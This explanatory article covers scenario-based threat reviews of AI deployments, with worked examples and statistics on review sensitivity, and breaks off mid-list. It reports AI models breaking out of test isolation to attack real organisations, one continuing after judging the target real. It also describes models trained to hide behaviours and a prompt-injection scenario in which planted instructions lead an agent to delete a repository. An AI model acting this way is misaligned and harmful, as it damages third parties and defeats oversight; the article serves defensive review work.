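# Scenario-based threat reviews for high-risk AI deployments

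## What a scenario-based threat review is and how a session runs

A scenario-based threat review is a facilitated session in which a team works through a described course of harm step by step, applies it to its own AI deployment, and states what would prevent, detect or limit that harm. Teams hold these reviews before a system goes into use, or during use when the system or its surroundings change. A review programme is the standing arrangement under which an organisation holds reviews, records the results and acts on them. It draws partly on a threat library, which is a maintained collection of described threats, and partly on anonymised incidents, which are accounts of real failures or near misses that leave out the people and the organisation but keep the causal sequence. No published study seems to measure whether these reviews make AI deployments safer, so the case for them has to rest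 on related evidence, much of it from fields such as aviation and emergency planning.

Threats in a library tend to be too general for a team to walk through. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal et al., 2025) distinguishes threat models from risk scenarios. A threat model describes a category of danger, such as AI systems that let developers without a security background build automated attack tools. A risk scenario adds particulars, such as the class of target and the time-frame. In one of the paper's scenarios, a talented developer uses language models to write ransomware quickly and sells it to several criminals. A scenario for a review likewise needs a starting condition, a series of steps and an outcome, because the team asks questions about the steps. These questions focus on critical assumptions, which are beliefs about the system or its safeguards that, if false, would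 make the deployment unsafe.

Scenario-based threat reviews descend from older practices. In the 1960s, engineers at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries began to go through plant designs in groups, pipe by pipe, asking what would happen with no flow, too much flow or reverse flow, and what would catch the problem. This became the hazard and operability study. In the 1990s, software engineers developed a similar practice called threat modelling, in which they trace how data moves through a program and ask at each point how an attacker could abuse it. Military war games and civil emergency planning contributed the tabletop exercise, in which participants discuss what they would do as a scenario unfolds. Gomez (2025), in *Threat Analysis to Identify Priorities*, applies the same risk-management reasoning to AI by listing the hazards, combining them into a scenario, checking which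 existing safeguards apply, and working on the gaps that remain. The comparison with industrial hazards is limited because an AI agent, unlike a leaking pipe, may try another route when the first is blocked.

### Two senses of "high-risk"

In the European Union, "high-risk" is a legal category that depends mainly on what a system is for. Article 6 of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, defines two groups of high-risk systems. The first consists of AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, under listed EU product laws, where those laws also require a third-party conformity assessment. The second consists of systems with uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The Commission's examples include CV-sorting software, credit scoring and the examination of visa applications. An Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of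 harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The obligations start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The other sense concerns the size of the possible harm, whatever the system is for. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars in damage. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the dangers the law addresses include cyberattacks without meaningful human intervention and models that evade their developer's control.

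A deployment can be high-risk in one sense only. CV-sorting software is high-risk under the European rules but is unlikely to kill anyone. A developer testing a powerful coding agent on its own machines may have no obligations under the rules for high-risk systems, even though the agent could put strangers' computers at risk if it escaped. Software development is not among the Commission's examples, and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, points out that Article 2(8) exempts testing before a system is put on the market or into service. An organisation that reviewed only legally high-risk deployments would therefore not review that trial.

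### Red teaming, evaluation, audit and rehearsal

Four other activities overlap with the review, and organisations sometimes count one as the other.

Red teaming means attacking a working system to see whether the attack succeeds. For example, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes how the company has unreleased models try to escape from the software that isolates its test machines, so that engineers can patch the weaknesses. A scenario-based threat review instead shows what the team knows. Because it doesn't involve an attack, it can take place before the system exists and can cover disasters that nobody could safely stage. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, a 2025 paper, uses "red teaming" more broadly, to include a "macro-level" activity that runs from a system's inception to its retirement. It also recommends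 premortems, in which a team is told that its plan has already failed and must explain why.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do under set conditions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains one common form, the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model receives a fictional scenario and must break into another machine on the network to retrieve a hidden piece of information. A high score shows that the model can break into machines of that kind, but not whether the safeguards around a particular deployment would hold against it. The review uses the score to help assess those safeguards.

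In an audit, outsiders check an organisation's claims against its evidence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) concerns one such check, in which an outside team examined the claims, arguments and evidence in Google DeepMind's structured case that a model lacks the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against its developers. In a scenario-based review, the organisation's own team mostly examines itself. This is quicker and involves people who know the system's recent history, but it gives outsiders less reason to trust the result.

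A response rehearsal starts at the point in a scenario where things have already gone wrong. In 2024 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, brought together more than 50 AI experts from government and industry for a four-hour tabletop exercise on a simulated incident involving an AI-enabled system. Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately planning for the political aftermath of a catastrophic AI event. By Curi's account, this planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. It may be prudent, but it doesn't test the safeguards that were supposed to prevent the event. Rehearsals and threat reviews do overlap in that both can address how to limit harm. Brennen (2026) advises in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* that every AI system have a short-term containment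 plan before deployment, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. Reviewers can ask whether the plan exists and whether anyone has tried it.

Perhaps the most similar published exercise in AI is the pilot workshop in *Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026). Violet teaming adds social and institutional questions to technical attack and defence. Participants followed one hypothetical AI capability through three sessions, each with a set role, objective, resources and constraints. They first played a US Defense Department advisory committee, then a well-resourced group planning to cause harm with a biological agent. In the third session, they looked for ways to keep the benefits from the first while dealing with the weaknesses from the second. Following one capability throughout let them see how early decisions affected later ones. But because the technology was hypothetical, there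 were no test logs for participants to request, and a scenario-based threat review depends on being able to request them.

### A session from start to finish

A fictional software company has built an AI coding agent that writes, runs and repairs programs on its own. The company wants it to work unattended, day and night, for two weeks on several hundred programming tasks. The agent will run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that the team believes is cut off from the internet.

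The session begins with the deployment and the decision to be made about it. Gekker and colleagues make this the first step in designing an evaluation, and their reason also applies here, since the decision determines which scenarios matter. If a decision-maker is responsible for only one jurisdiction and it has no nuclear plants, scenarios about nuclear plants can be left out. Gekker and colleagues also want experts to agree beforehand on the level at which a capability counts as dangerous, so that nobody argues over it after seeing the results. At the fictional company, the head of engineering must decide whether the trial starts on Monday. She announces before the session that she will not start it while any question about containment remains open.

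Next the team lists four critical assumptions: the sandbox has no route to the internet, the passwords and keys inside it don't work on anything outside it, the monitoring software would detect an attempt to get out, and somebody would then stop the run in time.

The facilitator, who comes from another department, chooses scenarios and incidents that test those assumptions. Many of them should involve no malicious attacker. Brennen cites a 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents, 95% of which involved no attacker. Those incidents date from 1988 to 2021, before today's agents, and press reports are not a random sample, but the figure is still a good reason not to spend the whole session on attackers. Some threats will not be in any library yet, so Meta's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), provides for workshops with outside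 experts to identify new ones.

For the coding agent, the facilitator can anonymise a real incident. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during capture-the-flag tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner had led to a misconfiguration that left the connection open without either company knowing. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic found all three cases on 24 July by searching 141,006 test runs, and the two organisations it had managed to reach had noticed nothing. Infosecurity Magazine reported in September that the search had missed a fourth case. In the anonymised scenario, an agent cannot finish its task with the resources it has, looks for others, finds an open internet connection, and breaks into an outsider's computer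 while everyone believes the agent is offline.

Each member writes down what would stop each step before the group discusses it. The outside reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* take the same precaution at their first reading, to avoid groupthink and help ensure complete coverage. At the fictional company, two people write that a firewall blocks the connection, one writes that the cloud provider handles it, and the test lead writes that the agent's instructions forbid it. If the infrastructure engineer had spoken first, the others would probably have agreed with him, and the session would not have revealed that the four people had three different ideas of what contains the agent.

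Then the group walks the sequence. At each step the facilitator asks: what stops this, and what evidence shows that it works?

In a weak session, the infrastructure engineer replies, "The sandbox is isolated." Nobody objects, the note-taker writes "network isolation in place," and the group moves to the next step. The engineer has given no evidence and would have said the same if the sandbox were not isolated.

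In a strong session, the reply leads to further questions about who last tested the isolation, how they did it, and what has changed since. The engineer recalls that a colleague tested it in March by trying to open an outside website from within the sandbox, which blocked the attempt. In May, the team added a package server so that the agent could install software libraries, and that server fetches anything it does not already hold from the internet. Nobody has checked whether the agent could reach other things through it. The group can discover this without anyone already knowing of a hole, by asking when and how the isolation was last tested and comparing the answer with the list of changes.

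Anthropic's own list of remedies is similar. In July the company wrote that carefully validating every internet access path before the tests and monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. In August it added that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and that it now asks its testing partners to verify isolation before every evaluation. Anthropic was writing with hindsight, so its account shows that "who last tested that?" would have been a good question, but not that anyone at a meeting in March would have asked it.

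Participants examine the later steps in the same way. If the agent does reach the internet, someone may suggest that it would recognise the systems as real and stop. The evidence for that is mixed at best. Of the three Claude models in the July disclosure, one kept attacking after concluding in its written reasoning that the target was real, another reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation, and a third stopped. Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. Someone else may say that the monitor would raise an alarm, but this helps only if a person believes the alarm. Anthropic found that human reviewers in its training programme had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty environments as false positives.

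Some teams will want numbers. Gomez breaks a threat into the steps that must all occur and estimates the likelihood of each. The probability of the harm is then the product

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where each p is the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. Take some invented figures for the coding agent: 0.5 that it goes looking outside the sandbox, 0.2 that it finds a route, and 0.4 that nobody stops it before it does damage. The product is 0.04. If the company tolerates a risk of 1%, an additional safeguard has to stop three-quarters of the remaining cases. Gomez concedes that the estimates are no exact science, and the example shows where they are most fragile. The 0.2 stands for the very thing the team has not checked. If the package server turns out to be an open door, that figure becomes 1 and the risk becomes 20%.

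Partway through, the facilitator introduces an inject, a new piece of information that changes the situation. In this session, the inject is written on a slip of paper and says that the monitoring service goes down for an update at two in the morning. Every answer that relied on the monitor now fails. The on-call engineer says he would stop the run himself if he happened to be looking, but neither he nor the test lead knows whether he is allowed to do that without waking her.

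The team then records any assumption that is false, unproven or unowned as a finding. Each finding needs an owner, a date and a check that could fail.

| Assumption | Finding | Owner | Check | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sandbox has no route to the internet | Unproven: last test in March, package server added in May | Infrastructure engineer | Try every permitted connection from inside the sandbox, including the package server | Wednesday |
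| The monitor would notice an attempt to get out | Unproven: no test on record | Security engineer | Make a harmless attempt without warning the people who watch the alarms | Thursday |
| Somebody would stop the run in time | Unowned: nobody on call has clear authority | Test lead | Have the engineer on call halt a practice run at night | Friday |

The fourth assumption, about passwords and keys, produces no finding. The security engineer opens the log of a scan from the previous day, which searched the sandbox for working credentials and found none. The group can see from the log what the scan covered.

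The last step is the decision. On Wednesday the infrastructure engineer runs his check and a request gets out through the package server, so the first finding changes from unproven to false. The head of engineering postpones the trial. The engineer restricts the server to a fixed set of libraries and repeats the check, and the other two owners complete theirs. The trial starts nine days late, on condition that someone repeats the isolation check before each new batch of tasks.

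After the weak session, she would have had a clean result, which is a review that ends with no finding, and the trial would have started on Monday. How much a clean result should reassure her depends on two probabilities. A review's sensitivity is the probability that it produces a finding when a serious flaw exists, and its false-alarm rate is the probability that it produces one when no serious flaw exists. Together they determine the review's probative value, or how much its result should change a reasonable person's belief about safety. The session in which the team accepted "the sandbox is isolated" would have produced a clean result with or without the hole in the package server. It was a ceremonial review, meaning that the team followed the procedure and kept a correct record, but the facts could hardly have changed the result.

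## Theory: what a review must be able to do to test an assumption

A review that finds no problems is evidence of safety only if it would probably have found one had the assumption been false. The weak session on the coding agent does not meet this condition.

### How far a clean result should move a belief

Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes it possible to calculate what a clean result is worth. The calculation is easiest with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 20% chance of a serious flaw corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Let s be the review's sensitivity and f its false-alarm rate. If a serious flaw exists, the review comes out clean with probability 1 − s. If none exists, it comes out clean with probability 1 − f. Then

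odds of a flaw after a clean result = odds before × (1 − s) / (1 − f).

Suppose, for illustration, that the head of engineering thinks there is a 20% chance of a serious flaw in the sandbox, and the review has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. A clean result multiplies the odds of a flaw by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. The odds fall from 0.25 to 0.11, and the probability from 20% to 10%. That is useful, but probably less than most people expect from a formal sign-off. To get from 20% to 1% with a single clean result, the review would have to catch about 96% of serious flaws. A finding multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.1, or 6, and raises the probability of a flaw from 20% to 60%.

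When s equals f, the multiplier is 1 and the 20% stays at 20%, however large s is. A review that produces findings in nine sessions out of ten, whether or not there is a flaw, is as uninformative as one that never produces any, so an organisation can't repair a ceremonial programme by demanding more findings. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) describes a similar problem in software inspection, where engineers read a document to find its defects. If managers judge an inspection by whether it finds a minimum number of defects, inspectors may find just enough to pass, regardless of the document's quality.

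### Severe tests and sensitive beliefs

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, arrives at much the same condition without assigning probabilities to beliefs. She holds that a claim has passed a severe test if the test would very probably have exposed any error in it. *The safe, the sensitive, and the severely tested* (Gardiner and Zaharatos, 2022) explains her minimum requirement that data agreeing with a claim are not good evidence for it if the method was practically guaranteed to produce agreement. Mayo calls such cases "Bad Evidence, No Test". In an example the paper adapts from her, a wrestler back from a month abroad infers from the fit of her jeans that she has gained less than five pounds. She could have gained more than that in muscle and the jeans would still fit. A scale is a much better test, and adding a second scale improves it further.

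In *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025), Mayo makes it a condition of having evidence at all that the test probably would have found evidence against the claim "just if" the claim is false. "Just if" means "if and only if", so the condition covers false alarms as well as misses.

Severity depends on the claim as well as the test. Gardiner and Zaharatos imagine a manufacturer that compares 30 refrigerators with a modified motor against 30 without. The modified ones use less energy, and the difference is statistically significant. But the modification only pays for itself if it saves at least half a kilowatt, and the same data give a severity of about 0.03 for that claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. The coding-agent team's check in March has a similar problem. Trying to open an outside website is a reasonable test of whether the agent can browse the web, but a poor test of whether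 the sandbox has any route to the internet. If the note-taker writes "isolation tested", the record will overstate what the team has evidence for.

Theorists of knowledge call a belief "sensitive" if the person would not hold it were it false. Gardiner and Zaharatos warn that statisticians use the word differently, and s here is sensitivity in the statisticians' sense. The related philosophical sense is still useful because it separates evidence that makes a claim probable from evidence that tests it. In one of Gardiner and Zaharatos's cases, security footage shows 99 of 100 prisoners attacking a guard. Any given prisoner is then 99% likely to be guilty, but the evidence against him would be the same if he were the one who refused to join in. The success of a team's last fifty deployments is the same kind of evidence that a new sandbox is secure. It may justify a low starting estimate of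 the risk, but the team would have the same record if this sandbox had a hole.

No test can exclude every way of being wrong. Gardiner and Zaharatos propose that an inquirer has to rule out the errors that could easily happen and may ignore far-fetched ones, such as a scale that weighs everything correctly except the wrestler. Overlooking a package server added in May is clearly an error that could easily happen. Philosophers disagree about which errors are far-fetched enough to ignore, and this is probably harder to decide for AI agents than for refrigerators, because an agent that searches for a way out can make an unlikely route likely.

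### Reviews that share blind spots

After one clean result, the head of engineering might order a second review. If it is independent of the first, it still has a 60% chance of catching a flaw that the first team missed. A second clean result then multiplies the odds of a flaw by 0.44 again, which lowers the probability from 10% to about 5%. But if the second team works through the same scenarios, reads the same diagrams and questions the same engineer, it will mostly repeat the first team's result, whether or not there is a flaw. The multiplier is then close to 1, and the probability stays at about 10%.

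Anthropic's search for break-ins by its own models is an example of a check with a blind spot. The first scan relied on a search by an AI agent and missed a set of test runs that also had internet access. Repeating that search would probably have missed them too. Anthropic says it found the runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts.

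There is a way to measure how much independence a group of judges has. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then k judges are worth about

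k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 2.18 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never bring the figure above about 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, against about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Taking models from different companies helped little, as the three most correlated pairs all crossed company lines.

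Human annotators did better, but they were still far from fully independent. Kohli estimates that ten of them were worth between four and six independent votes on the same kinds of task. The exact figures won't transfer to deployment reviews, because the tasks involved sorting pairs of sentences and the models were from 2024 and 2025. The direction of the effect matters most to companies that use AI models as reviewers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) documents how a model acting as judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. A company that asked one model to check a containment plan written by another would run that risk.

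### What a run of clean results reveals

Suppose the company reviews twenty different deployments and all come out clean. With the illustrative figures, the chance that any one review is clean is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.8. The chance of twenty in a row is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong. Serious flaws may be much rarer than 20%, or the reviews may catch far fewer than 60% of them. False alarms are probably also rarer than 10%, since at that rate even twenty flawless deployments would have only a 12% chance of all coming out clean.

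A manager can work out how suspicious to become. Suppose she begins with a 10% suspicion that the programme is ceremonial, meaning that it produces a finding in 1% of sessions whatever the facts, and otherwise assumes that it works as described above. After twenty clean results, her suspicion should be about 89%. A clean result for the next deployment should then lower her estimate that it has a flaw from 20% to only 19%. She would be less suspicious if she had also allowed for flaws being rare, because that could explain the clean results too.

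*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses the general pattern, in which a rare hidden failure makes every observation agree. In one example, a witness at a police line-up picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. But 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous, and in those 90% of witnesses choose him whether or not he is guilty. If the suspect was 50% likely to be guilty beforehand, no number of unanimous witnesses can then establish his guilt with 95% certainty. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues cite a rule of ancient Jewish law that freed a defendant if all the judges condemned him.

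In a review programme, the hidden failure would be in the programme itself, so it would affect every deployment reviewed. Safety researchers call a related condition probative blindness. Organisations can also have reasons for keeping empty reviews going. A record of clean results cannot show whether the deployments are good or the reviews are bad, so someone has to estimate the reviews' sensitivity.

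### Planting known flaws

The most direct way to do this is to plant flaws and count how many the reviewers find. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed the idea for software testing in 1972. In a threat review, a colleague from outside the team could alter the documents the team will see, with the decision-maker's knowledge. He might change the date of the last isolation test so that it falls before a major change to the network, or remove the evidence for a safeguard but leave in the assurance that it works. He would leave the live system alone and reveal the changes before anyone decides about the deployment. The share of planted flaws that lead to findings estimates s. Sessions on unaltered material that the organisation has checked thoroughly give an estimate of f.

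Reviewers have often missed most of the flaws that researchers planted to test them. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, inserted nine major errors into each of three test papers and sent them to 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*, a medical journal. On the first paper, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine errors. Training them made little difference. These reviewers worked alone and from a manuscript. A threat review team can question the people who built the system, so its sensitivity could well be higher, but it would be rash to assume so without a test.

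AI researchers have tested model auditing in a similar way. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and to avoid admitting it. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses at the behaviour. One of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat tools, and in 58% with the best additional tool, which uses a second model to write many varied prompts. Every model had a hidden behaviour and the agent knew to look for one, so the experiment did not measure a false-alarm rate.

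Access to evidence can matter as much as skill. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an "auditing game" in which several teams examined a model that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden objective. The teams that found the objective relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. This suggests estimating a threat review's sensitivity with the same logs and records that the team would have in a real session.

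The method has two weaknesses. The first is that small samples give imprecise estimates. If a team finds three of five planted flaws, the estimate is 60%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. Finding thirty of fifty narrows the interval to roughly 45% to 74%, so a programme would have to pool results from many sessions, which may hide differences between teams. The second is that planted flaws may not resemble real ones. Briand and colleagues cite software engineer John Musa's argument that planted flaws are much easier to find, which would make the estimate too high. In AuditBench, success depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. The best tool succeeded in 87% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. Its advantage over plain chat largely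 disappeared on models that had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger kind.

Real misses are therefore worth collecting too. In its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed mainly about the "sensitivity of the alignment assessment", Anthropic's tests for misbehaviour. METR noted some minor misaligned behaviours that the assessment had missed, and inferred that there might be others. Such cases prove that s is below 1, but we can't calculate s from them because nobody knows how many misses remain undiscovered.

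### Comparing two teams

The second way to estimate sensitivity needs no planted flaws. Biologists who want to know how many animals live in an area catch some, mark them, release them, and later see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. With hazards, one team's list plays the part of the marked animals. If the first team finds n₁ hazards, the second finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

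N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose two teams review the coding agent separately and find 12 and 10 hazards, with 6 in common. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so its own 10 are presumably about half of the total, which is then about 20. Together the teams found 16, which leaves about four that neither found. The first team's sensitivity to a single hazard is then about 60% and the second team's about 50%.

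Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, applied this method to two contractors competing to supply equipment to the British Ministry of Defence. Midway through the assessment phase, the contractors had listed 45 and 33 hazards for the basic system, with 22 in common, giving an estimated total of about 67. At the end of the phase they had listed 40 and 41, with 35 in common, and the estimated total was 47. Before these totals could be calculated, a safety auditor had to decide which entries meant the same thing, such as whether "exposure to excessive noise" matched "high audible noise level". Both teams were experienced, yet one had missed excessive vibration and the other inadequate ventilation.

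Other pairs of teams have agreed much less. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, held two workshops on the same British service for patients taking blood-thinning drugs. The participants had matching professional backgrounds, but each workshop used a different method. One workshop identified 61 risks and the other 72, and each identified fewer than half of the risks the other found. By the reasoning above, each workshop found fewer than half of all the risks. That inference is rough because the two groups partly differed in what they considered within scope.

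The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. When some are easier, both teams tend to find those, so the overlap grows and the estimate is too low. Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on NASA software documents and teaching examples with known defects. None was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and the underestimate could be substantial. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also report underestimates in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*. The figure of 20 hazards for the coding agent is better read as a minimum.

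A shared threat library can make the estimate far worse. Suppose the coding agent has 40 hazards, the library covers 20 of them, and both teams look only for those 20. The first team finds 12, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The formula again gives 20, and the 20 hazards outside the library have no effect on the result. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes the same problem with AI judges. Estimates that rely on agreement between models fail when the models share errors, and a self-consistent shared error leaves no contradiction to detect. The two defence contractors used the same safety standard and both worked with checklists, so their large overlap at the end may mean that they had found nearly everything or that they had looked in the same places. A company using the method could reduce the problem, but not remove it, by having one team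 work without the library and draw on different sources of evidence.

### Objections

In practice nobody knows the sensitivity of a particular review, and a formula with an unknown quantity in it may look like false precision. The formula is still useful for seeing how much depends on that quantity. With a starting probability of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, a clean result has these effects:

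| Sensitivity | Probability of a flaw after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 16% |
| 0.6 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 3% |

A decision-maker who can't tell which row applies should not act as if the last one does. She can also improve the review without any numbers by asking, before the session, what the team would see if each assumption were false and whether anything on the agenda would show it. For the package server, the answer would have been a connection log or a new test, and she could have required either.

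A review mostly tests ordinary assumptions, such as that a network is configured correctly, and misconfigured networks are not rare. The objection that catastrophes are too rare to supply a starting probability is therefore weaker than it seems. People who disagree about the starting probability can also agree on the multiplier. With the illustrative figures, a clean result lowers a starting probability of 50% to 31%, and one of 2% to 0.9%. Mayo's approach doesn't need a starting probability.

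Leaving out the starting probability has a drawback, however. Gardiner and Zaharatos give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that detects 99% of cases but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 2% chance of having the disease. Similarly, if a kind of serious flaw is very rare, most findings of it will be false alarms, and a team that sees many false alarms may stop taking findings seriously. Follow-up checks that take little effort help with this. The theory helps little with harms that nobody has yet imagined, because no one can plant an example to see whether a review would catch it.

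Reviews also serve purposes other than finding flaws, such as teaching people how the system works and who is responsible for what. Participants in the two workshops on blood-thinning drugs found them useful, and Potts and colleagues value the chance to discuss work in terms of risk, though they conclude that neither method gives a comprehensive picture on its own. An engineer who learns in a session that he may stop a run without waking anyone has made the deployment safer, whatever the session's sensitivity. But that benefit comes from what he will do differently, and it gives the head of engineering no more reason to believe that the sandbox is closed. She would be wrong to start the trial because everyone had found the meeting useful.

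## Documents: threat libraries and anonymised incident collections

A review can only test the assumptions its scenarios touch, so it matters a lot where the facilitator gets those scenarios. Two sources are threat libraries, which describe what could go wrong, and incident collections, which describe what has gone wrong. Most of the libraries come from computer security and most of the incidents come from the press, so both have gaps.

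### Threat libraries

MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a detailed public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS sorts attacks into "tactics" (an attacker's aims at each stage) and "techniques" (ways of achieving them). The July 2026 release has 16 tactics and about 60 case studies (MITRE ATLAS, 2026), up from 15 tactics and 33 case studies in September 2025 (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE now releases updates monthly and has started a "rapid response" format for analysing new incidents.

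Each technique has a maturity label. "Feasible" means that researchers have shown that the attack works, "Demonstrated" that someone has carried it out in a realistic exercise, and "Realized" that attackers have used it. Filtering by these labels saves time but can exclude relevant techniques. In July 2026, for example, escaping from a sandbox to its host machine was still only "Demonstrated". A facilitator who kept only the "Realized" techniques would have left it out, even though the plan for the coding agent depends on the sandbox.

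A bigger limitation is that ATLAS doesn't cover agents that cause harm by mistake, because it defines all its tactics by what an adversary is doing.

The lists from OWASP, a volunteer organisation for software security, are much shorter. Its 2025 list for language models and its list for AI agents, published in December 2025, each have ten entries, with example attacks and countermeasures. The first includes "excessive agency", meaning that a system has more permissions or independence than its task requires. The second includes tool misuse and rogue agents. A team can get through ten entries in an afternoon, but because each list is limited to ten, a threat that was left out may still be serious.

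The MIT AI Risk Repository is broader and less specific. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of 1,725 risks taken from 74 existing classifications. One taxonomy sorts the risks by how, when and why they arise, and another sorts them by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains (MIT AI Risk Repository, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*). The fourth version added nine classifications and about 200 risk categories (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025). Some of the 1,725 risks overlap, because different classifications often use different words for the same problem. The repository is probably most useful after the facilitator has chosen the scenarios, for checking which of the 24 subdomains they leave out.

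PLOT4ai, a library by the privacy engineer Isabel Barberá, is a set of cards with questions on them. The first version had 86 cards in eight categories, including safety, accessibility and human rights, so it covers many harms that can occur without an attacker. The questions suit a group session, but a team can answer many of them with just a yes or a no. The weak session on the coding agent went wrong because the group accepted a bare "yes", so the facilitator still has to ask for the evidence.

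### From a library entry to a scenario

This is the ATLAS entry on agents that destroy data, in outline:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0101) |
| Tactic | Impact |
| Applies to | AI agents |
| Maturity | Realized |
| Description | An adversary uses an agent's tools to destroy files, on particular systems or across a network |
| Created, last changed | November 2025, May 2026 |

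The entry has no starting condition and no steps, so a team can't walk through it. A case study in the same library helps supply both. In July 2025, a user of the code-sharing site GitHub planted instructions in the software for Amazon's coding assistant, telling an agent to delete files and cloud resources. A syntax error stopped the instructions from running, and no customers were affected.

Suppose the trial of the fictional coding agent is under way and the team meets again before a new batch of tasks. The package server now supplies only a fixed set of libraries. To hand in its work, the agent can create and delete files in the company's code repository. The facilitator could write this scenario:

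| Step | What might stop it | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider gains control of an approved library and publishes a version with instructions to AI agents hidden in its documentation | Nothing the company controls | None: assume that it happens |
| The package server fetches the new version | Approval of each version as well as each library | The server's settings and its last ten downloads |
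| The agent reads the documentation while fixing an error and follows the instructions | The model's training, or a filter on what it reads | A test with harmless planted instructions |
| The agent deletes the repository and every copy it can reach | An account without permission to delete | An attempt to delete a dummy project from the agent's account |
| Nobody notices until morning | An alarm for mass deletion | A record of the alarm going off in a night-time test |
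| The company loses months of work | A backup that the agent can't reach | The date when someone last restored files from it |

The second step tests an assumption that the engineer introduced with his own repair. He restricted which libraries the server may supply, but perhaps not which versions. The scenario also shows that a standard countermeasure doesn't fit this deployment. MITRE ATLAS recommends human approval for irreversible actions, but the company wants the agent to work unattended at night. The team would have to forbid such actions, delay them until morning, or wake someone to approve them.

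The facilitator should then run the scenario again without the attacker. This time the agent is clearing up after a failed test and deletes the wrong folder. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, cites news reports of agents wiping companies' codebases, so this scenario has precedents too. The first three steps no longer happen, so the approval of versions and the filter no longer apply. The restricted account, the alarm and the backup help in both cases, so it makes sense to check them first.

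### A rubric for judging scenarios

Few published tools help a facilitator judge whether a scenario is good. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rubric for scenarios used in red teaming. The researchers, from the US standards agency NIST and Carnegie Mellon University, asked 17 experts in American financial services about their organisations' main uses of AI and selected six from the answers, such as helping software developers and drafting credit memos. Claude Sonnet 4 expanded these into 107 scenarios in three stages. It first wrote titles and one-sentence descriptions, then users, outcomes, benefits, risks and measures, and finally a narrative and an objective for the testers. Researchers reviewed the output after each stage.

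The rubric has eight categories:

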